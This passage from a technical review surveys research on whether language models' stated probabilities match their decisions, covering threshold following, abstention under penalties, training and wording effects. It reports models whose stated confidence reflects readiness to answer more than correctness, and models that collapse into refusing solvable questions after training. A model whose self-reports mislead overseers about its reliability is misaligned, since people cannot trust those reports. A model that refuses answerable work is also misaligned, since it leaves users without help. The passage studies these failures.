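| Average | 6.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations, and it differed widely between problems, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek R1's stated probabilities left out a good deal on the heart disease problem and little or nothing on the others. The improvement was zero for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, perhaps only because it made nearly the same choice for every patient.

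Rounding and random variation can cause a failure of sufficiency even when the model isn't holding anything back. If a model believes that one patient has a 7% risk and another 12%, but says 10% for both, its decisions may still distinguish them. Answers can also vary randomly between conversations. If each answer is a noisy reading of one belief, a decision adds information just as a second stated probability would. Replacing the decision with a second stated probability would help to separate random variation from the other explanations.

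Yamin and colleagues describe the failures as small for the strongest models, which is fair for ordinary decisions. When the stakes are high, however, relying on the stated probabilities alone can cause a large loss, even if adding the agent's decisions would reduce the squared error only slightly. In the earlier example of 10,000 deletions with a stated risk of 0.05%, 500 really carry a 2% risk. Suppose that the agent refuses exactly those 500 when it makes the decisions itself. Deleting everything would lose about 4,800 on average, while following the agent's decisions would gain about 4,700. Yet adding these decisions to the stated probabilities would reduce the squared error by only about 1.2%, less than the average reduction for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

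The monotonicity results were more favourable. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices clearly moved in a consistent direction as the stated risk rose. In another 6, the results were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same between neighbouring groups. Only Llama's choices on fever clearly violated monotonicity. No model showed a clear rise throughout on diabetes.

Llama's results on colic show why both tests are needed. Its choices followed its stated risk more closely there than in any other combination, but they also contained considerable information that was missing from the stated risk.

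### One hidden belief behind 16 answers

Smolin and Wilder treat a model's belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly, whereas comparing one stated probability with one decision treats that statement as the belief. For each case, they collected 16 answers from a model. Three were about the probability: a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among ranges. The other 13 were decisions.

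The cases came from three domains. In the kidney cases, the model read a patient's profile and decided whether to screen for chronic kidney disease. In Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify opponents with secret roles, it read a transcript of a game between leading models and decided whether to vote out a particular player. In the scientific cases, it read about two versions of a survey experiment and decided which to prioritise for further testing, based on which would produce the higher average response.

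Smolin and Wilder assume that each decision depends on the hidden belief $z$ in a simple way:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Here $\beta$ is positive and measures how closely the decision follows the belief, and $\alpha$ determines the threshold at which the model answers yes half the time. If the threshold is 10% and $\beta$ is 2, the model answers yes 18% of the time when its belief is 5%, and 84% of the time when its belief is 20%. As $\beta$ grows, the model comes closer to always answering yes above the threshold and no below it. Each decision has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which stay the same for every case in a domain, so only $z$ can account for differences between patients.

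The researchers estimated these numbers from some of the cases and made predictions for others. They inferred a new patient's $z$ from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. To score the predictions, they took pairs of cases in which the model's actual answers differed and counted how often the prediction ranked the two correctly, which random guessing would do half the time. The predictions were right for 80% to 95% of pairs for the strongest of the nine models, but were much less accurate for weak models.

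The formula's simplicity matters because a flexible enough formula could fit almost any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder also tried a second hidden number and more flexible curves, and neither noticeably improved the predictions. For the strongest models, the method even worked on types of instruction and whole domains that were left out of the fitting. A formula that only captured patterns specific to one set of prompts would probably have failed there.

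For the best models, the single stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the full set of answers. If the full set ranked 90% of pairs correctly, for example, the stated probability alone would rank at least 86% correctly. For weak models, it was a much poorer summary of the full set. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated a task under identical conditions, most models stated similar beliefs each time, and similar beliefs usually led to the same or a neighbouring decision.

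These results suggest that a strong model's stated probability is connected to its choices. They conflict less with the failures of sufficiency than they may appear to. Smolin and Wilder also measured how much decisions revealed about the truth beyond the inferred belief, and found little for capable models. One would expect this if much of the extra information in an action comes from noise in the single stated number. But they inferred the belief partly from the decisions under test, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

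### Where the models set their thresholds

A model that ranks deletions perfectly by risk can still make bad decisions if it uses the wrong threshold. For example, it might go ahead with any deletion whose risk is below 1% when the threshold should be 0.1%.

Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the models' actual thresholds with the ones in their instructions. They instructed the models to use thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and expressed each as a probability, as how many times worse a missed case was than a false alarm, and as a bet. For the 5% threshold, a missed case was 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the equivalent bet gained 19 points if the event happened and lost 1 point if it didn't.

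The reported results cover three models of increasing strength: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and the wording made little difference to it. The weaker models' thresholds changed with the wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action described differently. Risk aversion could explain this, so it isn't necessarily irrational.

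The weaker models' decisions still varied systematically with the inferred belief, but like readings from a thermometer with the wrong markings, they rose and fell correctly while giving the wrong values. A developer with enough past decisions could correct this error for one prompt, but the correction might not work for a prompt with different wording.

The lowest threshold in these tests, 5%, is about 50 times the threshold in the deletion example. For kidney disease, the question about ranges also had a single option for every probability below 5.07%. With roughly 100 test cases per domain, the experiment was unlikely to include events as rare as 1 in 1,000. These results can't show whether a model that follows a 5% threshold would follow a 0.1% threshold equally well or would treat both as "act if there is any real chance".

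### Wrong beliefs and wrong actions

When researchers know the true probability and set the penalties for wrong choices, they can measure how much of a model's loss comes from its beliefs and how much from its actions. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with invented datasets. Each prompt listed past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and then described a new case. In separate prompts, the model stated the probability for the new case and chose an action under each of nine decision thresholds.

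Let $K(a)$ be the expected cost of action $a$ under the true probability. If $a^*$ is the best action, $a_p$ is the action that would be best if the stated probability were true, and $a$ is the action the model takes, its regret is

$$K(a) - K(a^*) = \big[K(a_p) - K(a^*)\big] + \big[K(a) - K(a_p)\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss from a wrong stated belief. The second is the loss from departing from that belief, and it can be negative. Suppose a missed case has a loss of 4 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, so acting is better when the risk is above 20%. The true risk is 30%, and the model states 10% but acts anyway. The expected loss is 0.7 for acting and 1.2 for not acting. Following the stated belief would have meant not acting, so the first bracket is 0.5. The model acted instead, so the second is −0.5 and the total regret is zero. In such a case, the model may have acted on a better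 belief than the one it stated.

On problems with at most one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors that lowered expected utility at any threshold, and neither did Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. With five features, Gemini and Claude lost some expected utility, mainly because their stated beliefs were wrong. More accurate probabilities should therefore improve these models' decisions more than better use of the probabilities they already state.

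GPT-5.5 without reasoning had the opposite problem and often failed to act on its stated beliefs, even in the simplest cases. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probability outright, it chose the action implied by that probability only 87% to 90% of the time. With medium reasoning, it chose that action reliably. The true probabilities in these problems ranged from 2% to 98%, so this test also leaves out rare disasters.

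### What a stated belief describes

Smolin and Wilder's approach fits interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a roughly rational agent with that belief. Daniel Dennett is the view's best-known defender, and Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied it to language models.

Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, argues that a system counts as having beliefs only if we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it forms sensible beliefs and pursues its goals in light of them. Predictability alone is not enough, since a clock is highly predictable but attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. Some standard of rationality is necessary, because strange enough beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour. Wilder accepts that neither people nor models fully meet such a standard, but thinks that strong models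 come close enough on simple decisions to count as having beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that language models believe anything. This dispute matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a model than whether the model's stated number captures what drives its behaviour. Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the bad bets and think both contribute. The way researchers ask for a belief may not elicit the one the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed belief to elicit.

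A stated belief can also predict choices well and be a poor guide to the truth. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. The models later decided whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know", a choice that had not been mentioned when they stated their confidence.

In four models without reasoning, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 when the models used a verbal scale and 0.20 when they used numbers, but only about 0.02 for token probabilities. The same was true of stated confidence in four reasoning models.

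Even well-calibrated confidence would predict a model's decisions somewhat better than it predicts correctness. If a model answers whenever its confidence exceeds 60%, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, but 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence will still be wrong. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the decisions but was almost useless for predicting correctness. Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect how ready the model is to stand by an answer, which has little to do with the evidence for it.

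This conclusion depends on the token probabilities capturing most of the model's evidence about its answer. It also concerns confidence in the model's own answers, and a forecast about a patient or a set of files may work differently. Still, it limits what consistency can show, because if a model's stated probability and its decision both reflect the same unfounded readiness to act, they will agree and both be wrong.

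There is also direct evidence that a model can have the relevant information and not use it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the small open model gpt-oss-20b move through a text-based maze. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but chose that direction anyway.

Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its activations and its preferences from its moves, then computed how much value it lost by not taking the best action under those beliefs. The loss was 0.47 when the model had to act at once and 0.27 after it reasoned. The exact figures are uncertain because the estimated preferences predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

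Training can also make a model's actions diverge from its stated beliefs. When Sun and colleagues rewarded models only for good decisions, the decisions improved without a matching improvement in the stated probabilities. Those probabilities would then be a poor explanation of what the models chose.

A scaffold that receives only the stated probability loses any extra information the model's own choice would have provided. In the deletion problem, code could request both and go ahead only if both favour deletion. This precaution has little downside, because a needless stop does far less harm than a bad deletion. It doesn't help when the stated probability and the choice share an error.

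## Whether models become more cautious when errors cost more

A model that acts on its beliefs should answer fewer questions as the penalty for a wrong answer rises. In tests on models from 2025, most hardly reduced how often they answered, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one. Code that applies the correct rule to a model's stated confidence reduces the losses, but on very hard questions the models would have scored even better by never answering. Training can make a model cautious, though so far it has rarely produced one that adjusts its caution to the penalty in the prompt.

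### Answering under a stated penalty

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents RiskEval, a test in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. This is the same go-or-stop choice as before, where answering means going ahead and λ is the ratio of L to G. A model should therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% when λ is 1, 90.9% when λ is 10, and 99.0% when λ is 100.

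The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions meant to be hard for AI). The prompt stated the penalty, and the model either abstained or answered and gave its confidence.

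Stated confidence rightly stayed almost the same at every penalty. But the models also went on answering almost everything, including when λ was 100.

The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the model to "provide your best answer". A second version added that the model should decide based on its confidence, and abstain if that was too low, but this made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found the same with a prompt that asked models to maximise their expected score. Its 11 models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty from 1 to 100 hardly changed either figure.

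### Enforcing the rule in code

Wang and colleagues also calculated what each model would have scored if code had answered only when its stated confidence was above the threshold. To compare different penalties, they divided the average score by $1+\lambda$, which gives

$$\text{normalised utility} = \text{share answered} \times \left(\text{accuracy of those answers} - \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)$$

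Never answering scores 0, and a positive score requires accuracy above the threshold. These are the results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and more:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score, own decisions | Score, rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
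| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Depending on the model, between 12% and 62% of decisions were consistent with the model's stated confidence. Enforcing the decision rule raised scores by 0.31 to 0.69, but all ten models still scored below zero. A model with well-calibrated confidence would score zero or better on average under this rule, so the models' stated confidence must have been poorly calibrated, in addition to the models often failing to act on it.

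The models differ in how much each problem contributed. Enforcing the rule recovered nearly all of GPT-5 nano's loss relative to never answering. The remaining loss of 0.004 amounts to less than one wrong answer in the 128 questions at each penalty, so it could easily be chance. But the code must have done this by declining almost every question, which avoids losses but makes the model useless. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, enforcement recovered only 40% of the loss.

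Gemini 2.5 Flash also had the highest share of decisions that fit its confidence, but overconfidence raises this share in a model that answers almost everything, because such a model agrees with the rule mainly when its stated confidence is above the threshold. With the rule enforced, Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have answered about 62% of the questions, and its score implies that only about a fifth of those answers were right.

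On GPQA Diamond at the same penalties, enforcing the rule raised three models slightly above zero, with a best score of 0.007. A perfect model could score only 0.09 at a penalty of 10 and 0.01 at a penalty of 100, so gains on this scale are small. On GSM8K, nine of the ten models scored above zero without enforcement because they were right often enough to justify answering nearly everything. Enforcement slightly lowered GPT-5 nano's score there. The model was right about 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 81%, so the code declined many answers that were worth giving.

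### Confidence as readiness to answer

One possible reason enforcement falls short is that stated confidence partly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer, as Kumaran's two-stage experiments suggested. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, stated confidence predicted whether the model would later give its answer to a user better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. In the models without reasoning, the part of confidence on a verbal scale that token probabilities could not explain had a median AUROC of 0.64 for the later choice and 0.49 for correctness.

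The model's activations showed the same pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer, before the prompt offering the later choice, predicted that choice with an AUROC of about 0.94. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Code that applies a threshold to stated confidence may therefore select the answers a model was most willing to give, which are only somewhat more likely to be right.

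These results need not conflict with RiskEval, where decisions largely ignored stated confidence, because AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks the answers. A model can be less confident in the answers it would withhold and still withhold far too few of them. Kumaran's models also abstained much more often than RiskEval's, on 4% to 83% of questions depending on the model and the question set.

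Asking for the decision separately may have made abstaining easier than in RiskEval, where models had to answer or abstain in a single reply. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes earlier experiments by Wu and others that support this. Models made better choices when they faced the decision on its own, or when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value.

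### Why scoring rewards guessing

Models' reluctance to abstain may come from how developers score them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while one that admits it doesn't know scores nothing. Under this rule, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed score answers this way, including Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA.

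Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding separate tests for false statements would solve the problem, because a model that guesses would still do better on all the other tests. They propose changing the main benchmarks so that each question states a confidence threshold $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the SAT, have used similar penalties.

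They also argue for stating the threshold in the question. If the penalty is unknown, a bold model will do best under some penalties and a cautious one under others, but a single model can adapt and do best under all of them if the question states the penalty.

RiskEval's results fit this explanation, since a model that developers have selected for answering may keep answering even when a prompt mentions a penalty for errors. The results don't show that the proposal by Kalai and colleagues would fail, because they want developers to compete on scores that include the penalty, which is a much stronger incentive than one sentence in a prompt.

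A later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested four frontier models on short factual questions. Moon reports that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that never answers.

### When the wording matters more than the penalty

A higher abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is responding to the penalty. Moon gave 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the scoring rule at different thresholds. Some prompts also had a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The average share of questions on which the models abstained was as follows:

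| Prompt | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule alone | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, while the threshold had almost none. With the rule alone, the models even abstained slightly less at higher thresholds. On 40% of the questions, one model made choices that no fixed belief about the answer could justify, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one.

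With the second prompt, the models were as cautious at 50% as at 90%, although they should have answered many more questions at 50%. An evaluator who had tested only that prompt at 90% might have wrongly concluded that the models were cautious because errors were heavily penalised.

Poor self-knowledge explains only part of the failure. In another experiment, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.037. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, but when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points.

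*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found a clearer response. The researchers prompted four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, to choose an answer, rate their confidence and withhold the answer if the rating was below a given threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. Altering Gemma's activations to make it more confident lowered its abstention rate, and making it less confident raised the rate, so confidence at least partly caused the decisions.

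The models still applied the threshold inaccurately. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. Even a random guess among the four options had a 25% chance of being right, so GPT-4o should have answered every question.

Rewarding abstention may also work better than punishing errors. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini made fewer errors on the questions they answered when the prompt offered 0.2 to 0.8 points for abstaining. This held for every combination of reward and penalty tested. Moon interprets the results to mean that the presence of a reward matters more than its size. If so, the prompt makes a model more cautious in general but doesn't get it to weigh rewards and penalties against each other.

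### Training with the penalty

If the usual training reward encourages guessing, an obvious remedy is to change the reward. Mohamadi and colleagues used RiskEval's scoring as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They trained a separate copy of the model for each penalty.

On logic puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B got about 15% wrong when errors carried no penalty and fewer than 2% wrong when the penalty was 1. It abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones, so it had learned to tell them apart.

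On difficult mathematics problems, training with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers cut Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost zero to 34%. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, the copy trained without a penalty would average about −0.25 per problem, and the copy trained with the penalty about +0.35. The second score is well above that of never answering, which enforcement could not achieve on Humanity's Last Exam, but the model could solve most of these mathematics problems.

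High penalties can make a model stop answering entirely, as happened to the copy trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a similar collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was right 70% of the time when it answered, so its answers broke even on average at a penalty of 2.34. After training with four times that penalty, the model abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had previously solved in all eight attempts, which a selective model would have kept answering.

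Such a collapse may be temporary. In one run by Mohamadi and colleagues with a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% early in training and later fell to 10%. But a model that stops answering altogether produces no right answers for training to reward, so it may never recover.

Training also fixes how cautious each of these models is. *TruthRL*, another training method, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) notes that this sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. A user for whom errors are 100 times as harmful would need a different model.

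Mohamadi and colleagues therefore tried to train a single model to handle every penalty, by varying the penalty between 0 and 10 and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the stated penalty increased, compared with 34 across the separately trained copies. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average, performed slightly better. The varying penalty apparently acted mostly as noise during training.

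Later attempts had similar problems. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% in the prompt, then tested it at 65% and 85%. None of their changes to the training produced a consistent gain.

Training a separate copy of the model to judge whether an answer was right worked better. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this judge let through 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A filter based on the original model's own assessment let through 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. But on a second set of questions, which the judge had not been trained on, giving only the answers it let through scored worse than never answering.

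Moon trained OLMo 3 7B at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds corrected the order, and the model answered 64% of questions at the 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made the model answer 93% of questions at the 75% threshold, a failure that tests without that instruction would not have revealed.

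### Why the strongest models did better in the hidden-belief study

GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions came close to the instructed thresholds in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, which seems to conflict with RiskEval's results. Differences between the models tested probably explain part of this. RiskEval's ten models all came out in 2025, and several are small, cheap versions. The weaker models in the hidden-belief study also missed their thresholds, so models may have become better at following thresholds.

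The stakes were also lower, since one error was between 2 and 19 times as bad as the other, whereas RiskEval's penalties went up to 100. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ranges overlap. RiskEval's models did badly at a penalty of 10, and the models tested by Mohamadi and colleagues hardly reacted when the penalty rose from 1 to 5.

The kind of decision may matter more. Smolin and Wilder asked models about outside events, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and either choice, screening or not screening, fully answers the question. In RiskEval, the cautious option is to give no answer, which ordinary scoring discourages. In the medical tests by Yamin and colleagues, however, some models were cautious and deferred on nearly every patient.

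To make a decision about its own answer, a model must also judge its own reliability, and Kumaran found stated confidence to be a poor guide there. Following a threshold is less demanding than scoring well. GPT-5.6 Terra could apply a 10% threshold to a wrong estimate of a patient's risk, and this would still count as following the instruction in the hidden-belief study.

No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations. Running GPT-5.6 Terra on RiskEval at penalties of 2 to 19 would hold the model and the cost ratios fixed while changing the kind of decision. If the model still answered almost everything, neither newer models nor milder stakes could explain the difference.

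## How reasoning text and wording change a choice

If two descriptions of a decision give the same states, odds and payoffs, they should lead to the same choice, a requirement called description invariance. Language models often violate it because their output depends on all the text in their context, including what they have just written. Models trained to reason come close to meeting it in simple gambles, where they can calculate the best option, but their advice still changes with the wording when the payoffs are vague. Their written reasoning helps people predict what they will do, but it sometimes omits a factor that changed the decision.

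### One case, several lines of reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers writes a passage $r$ about the case $x$, and then chooses on the basis of both. Its overall chance of choosing action $a$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

The program that runs the model usually samples each token at random from the model's probabilities, so two runs on the same case can produce different passages. In the file-deletion example, one passage might begin with the two years in which nobody has opened the files, and another with the legal department's past request for similar ones. The rest of the reasoning then builds on a different start, even though the evidence is the same.

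Smolin and Wilder measured how much the reasoning text affects the probabilities that Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 state. They took 30 cases from each of their three domains (kidney disease, Werewolf and survey experiments). For each case, the model wrote five separate passages about how likely the event was, without having to commit to a number. It then stated a probability five times after each passage, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. About half of the variation among answers to the same case came from which passage the model had written.

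That figure is a share, so it doesn't show how far apart the answers were. If the answers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the passages alone would account for a standard deviation of about 7 points.

In a second experiment, the models wrote 20 passages per case and answered all 16 questions after each one. The researchers predicted the decisions from the stated probabilities, and vice versa. These predictions were generally more accurate when the probability and the decision followed the same passage, sometimes by a wide margin, but they usually retained some accuracy when the passages differed. So the models had a fairly stable view of each case, and each passage shifted it. A probability stated in one run is therefore an imperfect guide to the same model's decisions in another.

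### Deliberation or noise

A belief can legitimately change during reasoning. A model might notice halfway through that a backup disk is in the same building as the original, and this should change its answer. Averaging that answer with four others that overlooked this would make the result less accurate. But since all the passages start from the same evidence, a perfect reasoner would reach the same probability every time. The branching experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it can't show how much of the variation came from useful insights.

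He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, proposed a test that can detect one kind of bad reasoning. By the law of iterated expectation, a rational forecaster's belief $b$ should not change on average, whatever its starting value:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta b \mid b] = 0$$

The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. A separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at each step. The researchers then fitted a line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief, and used its slope as the score. A positive slope means the tested model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned.

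The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 setups with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On forecasting questions it averaged 0.037 per step, so a forecast that started at 80% would move up by about 2 points per step relative to one that started at 20%. Setups with slopes further from zero generally produced less accurate forecasts, which suggests that the extra confidence was mostly unjustified, rather than a correction of first answers that were too close to 50%.

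*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* reports that newer reasoning models, under the same kind of test, overreacted to new data instead of showing this pattern. The two results are compatible because the models in the biochemical study received new measurements between updates, while He and colleagues studied how models reason without searching for outside evidence.

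If the variation between passages is mostly noise, averaging reduces it. Let $V$ be the variance of a single answer to a given case, with half of it due to the passage. The average over $m$ passages, with $n$ answers after each, has variance

$$\frac{V}{2m} + \frac{V}{2mn}$$

Suppose single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of five answers has a standard deviation of 7.7 points if they all follow the same reasoning passage, and 4.5 points if each follows a new one. Rerunning the reasoning therefore gives a steadier estimate than repeating only the final question.

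A high-stakes choice can also depend on whether the user averages probabilities or counts votes. Suppose four runs put the risk of deleting the files at 0.01% and a fifth puts it at 1%. The average is 0.21%, above the 0.1% threshold, so the agent should keep the files, but under a majority vote it would delete them.

### The same odds as a gain or a loss

A 60% chance of success is the same as a 40% chance of failure, but people often respond differently to the two descriptions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether language models do too. They wrote 240 scenarios about someone considering a consequential step, such as a treatment or an investment. The scenarios covered healthcare, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. The chance of a good outcome was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and the prompt stated either that chance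 or the chance of not getting the good outcome. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each version in a separate conversation.

The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of comparisons. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 22.8% and GPT-5 at 33.4%. Only 0.63% of comparisons were direct reversals between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, followed by "yes" to "uncertain".

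How much these changes matter depends on what happens after an "uncertain" answer. If a person reviews every case that doesn't get a "yes", a change from "uncertain" to "no" makes little difference. But based on the published counts, an agent that acted only on a "yes" would act under one wording and not the other in about 11% to 13% of comparisons, which is much higher than the rate of direct reversals.

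Random variation explains only a small part of the effect of wording. In a smaller test with three models and more conversational prompts, repeated answers to the same wording differed 7.1% of the time, while answers to different wordings differed 34.3% of the time.

Stating both probabilities in the prompt, for example a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, was the most effective remedy. It cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the model to work out the complementary probability itself cut the rate only to 22.8%. A scaffold can add the second probability automatically whenever it has the first for a two-way outcome.

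The models' responses to wording could be defensible. Someone who asks about the chance of failure may care more about failing, and most of the scenarios did not specify how good or bad the outcomes would be, so the models might have been responding to a hint about the user's utilities. Stating both probabilities removes the hint and makes the advice consistent, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't show that the advice was better because they had no answer key for most scenarios. Their study also didn't test probabilities below 20%.

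### Uncertainty words in place of numbers

Replacing numbers with words can change how willing a model appears to take risks, even when the researchers try to match the words to the numbers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, studied this using prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people depart from expected utility. The theory values money as a gain or loss from a reference point:

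$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\sigma} & \text{if } x \ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\sigma} & \text{if } x < 0\end{cases}$$

The exponent $\sigma$ describes how quickly additional money becomes less valuable to the decision maker. If $\lambda$ is above 1, losses count for more than equal gains. The parameter $\gamma$ describes how the decision maker distorts probabilities. At $\gamma = 1$ there is no distortion, and below 1 the decision maker gives small probabilities too much weight.

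The researchers gave each model 35 choices between two lotteries, 256 times each, and fitted the three prospect-theory parameters to the choices. The lotteries come from an earlier experiment with people, whose $\lambda$ was 2.63. The models' $\lambda$ ranged from 0.01 to 4, which seem to be the limits of the fitting procedure. For two of the seven models, prospect theory described the choices so poorly that the fitted parameters had little meaning.

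The researchers then estimated what number each model attached to 14 expressions, such as "likely", and rewrote the lotteries with words that roughly matched the original odds. Qwen2.5-32B's fitted attitude to losses varied with where the words appeared. The last column below uses the fitted values to calculate the smallest prize for which the model would accept a coin flip that might lose $10:

| Words replaced numbers in | Fitted $\lambda$ | Smallest acceptable prize |
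|---|---|---|
| Neither option | 1.21 | $14 |
| The safer option, in lotteries without losses | 1.34 | $17 |
| The safer option, in all lotteries | 0.95 | $9 |
| The riskier option | 2.01 | $29 |
| Both options | 1.82 | $27 |

The two largest values are the least reliable because their fits don't meet the researchers' own accuracy standard. Some phrases were also poor matches for the probabilities they replaced. For this model, "somewhat likely" replaced 10%, although the model had treated the phrase as about 46%. The new fits use rescaled probabilities, which should correct for part of the mismatch.

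The distortion of probabilities also changed with the wording. In the values fitted to Mistral 7B's choices, a 10% chance counted as about 19% when the lotteries used numbers and about 5% when both options used words. Such a model would be too cautious about a 10% risk in the first case and too bold in the second.

All the models in the word experiment were small open models from 2024, and they were prompted to answer without reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence about a model that can calculate.

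### Gambles a model can calculate

Models trained to reason are much more consistent when choosing between gambles with explicit payoffs. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and 360 people on choices between two gambles. They varied the order of the gambles, the gain or loss wording, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. Their benchmark was a simulated agent that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff.

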